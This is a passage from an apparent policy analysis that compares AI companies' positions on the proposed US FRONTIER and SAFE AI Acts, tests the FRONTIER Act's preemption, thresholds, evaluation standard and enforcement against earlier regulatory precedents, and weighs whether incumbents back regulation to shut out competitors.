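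OpenAI's June plan conflicts with all three bills, because it would give CAISI no power to block a model and proposes preemption. Anthropic's June framework is compatible with much of the FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills, but its October draft is not. Neither document commits the company to supporting or opposing a particular bill.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, wants one national rulebook for AI. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA attributes to faster adoption of AI, using its own productivity assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the FRONTIER Act, which even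 in July would have preempted only a few kinds of frontier rule. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill.

### The conditions and their precedents

| Condition | What AI companies have sought | Closest precedent | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | One national law on frontier safety in place of state laws | Chemicals law of 2016 | States lost some powers, and the EPA missed most of its deadlines |
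| Liability | ITI wants limits; OpenAI and Anthropic reject blanket immunity in their 2026 plans | Vaccine law of 1986 | Makers stayed in the market, and a fund compensated injured people |
| Thresholds | Duties only for developers with large budgets or revenue | Tonnage bands in REACH | Small sellers paid less, and regulators received less data |
| Timing | OpenAI would allow release if the evaluation is late | Chemicals law of 1976 | Most new chemicals went ahead after a quick screening |
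| Coverage of rivals | International standards for all frontier developers | CFC treaty of 1987 | Producers switched to substitutes, and the ozone layer is recovering |

OpenAI's condition on timing has the worst precedent. A company gains most from automatic permission after a missed deadline when the regulator is short of staff, which is also when the regulator is most likely to miss dangerous models. Congress abandoned automatic permission for drugs in 1962 and for new chemicals in 2016. The drug fees introduced in 1992 are a better precedent, because they gave the FDA money and deadlines but did not let a company sell a drug just because the agency missed a deadline. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

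The demand that regulation cover rivals has its best precedent in CFCs, but it is harder to meet for AI. A few companies made most CFCs, and governments could count the tonnes. Altman has proposed a US-led forum that would give members access to the technology if they follow the rules. That would attract countries that need American models, but it would appeal less to China, which has its own.

### The FRONTIER Act, step by step

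Four features help explain which earlier bargains worked: whether companies gained only if the government carried out the rule, whether outsiders could check it, whether it could survive without industry support, and whether the government had the means to enforce it. The FRONTIER Act is a good bill to test against these features because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the July version in detail.

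The duties it imposes increase with the developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model and report serious incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and more than $10 billion of such spending must hire a licensed evaluator as well. The Commerce Secretary may suspend a model for 45 days, or for 90 days after a formal finding, if it poses an imminent risk of a catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage.

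The July version of the bill mainly benefited companies through preemption of state laws, and the summary does not make this conditional on the regulator doing its work. A company could therefore benefit most if officials never licensed an evaluator. Trahan's November revision removes most of this benefit, which protects the public better but gives companies less reason to support the bill. As a compromise, Congress could set state laws aside only after the federal rules are in force, and only while the regulator meets its deadlines. The 2016 chemicals law has a similar clause that lets states act again when the EPA is late.

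Many of the provisions are specific enough for outsiders to check. The regulator has 180 days to write its main rules, evaluators have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, and fines can reach $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order. The central standard is much vaguer, because it requires an evaluator to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and could cause a $10 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 400, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model fails, but no existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities.

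The bill could probably survive a loss of industry support. Repeal would take an act of Congress, and state attorneys general could enforce the audit and reporting duties if federal officials lost interest. But the regulator could raise the thresholds by rule, and an official friendly to industry might use that power to exempt most developers. The November revision adds some protection against this, because states could respond with stronger laws.

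The FRONTIER Act's weakest part is its means of enforcement. Khan estimated that the June draft implied funding of roughly $100 million a year, but thought the harder problem was hiring experts, because AI companies pay them far more. Few of the evaluators exist yet. Because there are only about five leading developers, Khan suggests that government staff could do the evaluations instead, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, and that they would be faster and more independent. On these four features, the FRONTIER Act most resembles the 2016 chemicals law, which had clear deadlines but an agency too small to meet them.

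### Protecting incumbents or reducing danger

Critics say large AI companies support regulation because it will keep out competitors. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations to a tollbooth for startups trying to reach the frontier.

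Whether a rule keeps newcomers out depends on how large a burden it imposes. Suppose a yearly audit costs $5 million. A company that just reaches the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion in AI spending over three years spends about $333 million a year, so the audit adds 1.5 percent. For a company spending $10 billion a year, it adds 0.05 percent. Relative to its spending, the smaller company pays 30 times as much, but an extra 1.5 percent would seldom stop a company that can afford to train a frontier model. A slow licensing system could do more damage, since a startup may run out of money while it waits. Restrictions on downloadable models could also eliminate cheap competitors.

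The companies' defenders reply that the proposed duties fall mainly on the companies proposing them, and that many of those companies' employees fear the technology. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 although no law required it to, which probably cost it sales. Employees can be sincere in their fears even though most of them own shares, and a company can want both safety and an advantage, as DuPont did when it backed limits on CFCs.

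Because a company's motives can be mixed, the useful evidence is what it does when safety and profit conflict. Evidence in its favour includes supporting a duty that costs it more than it costs its rivals, accepting a safeguard that delays its own product, or lobbying in private for what it says in public. The forum post reports an impression that the companies opposed regulation more in private than in public, but documents are needed to support it. Anthropic's leaked draft is one such document, and it was weaker on preemption and evaluators than the company's public position.

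| Company | Terms that lawmakers could use | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, on SB 1047 and in June 2026 | Stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, endorsed SB 53, then circulated a bill weaker than its own framework |
| OpenAI | None on SB 1047, but detailed terms in June 2026 | Opposed SB 1047, praised lighter state laws after they passed, and supported much of the June draft |
| Google | Sought amendments to SB 1047 | Opposed SB 1047 and signed the EU's code |
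| Meta | Few | Registered concerns about SB 1047, praised SB 53 after it passed, and refused the EU's code |
| xAI | Few | Musk endorsed SB 1047, but xAI signed only part of the EU's code |

Campaign money makes the record even harder to interpret, because Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back rival groups. Brockman's gifts are personal, so they are weaker evidence about OpenAI than a company donation would be.

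The November revision of the FRONTIER Act provides an unusually clear test of why companies supported the bill, because it removes the feature industry wanted most, the preemption of stronger state laws. A company that supported the June draft because it would make AI safer has no obvious safety reason to oppose the new version. A company that withdraws its support without naming another defect probably valued the preemption more than the safeguards. One that still supports the bill would be accepting federal duties without relief from state ones.
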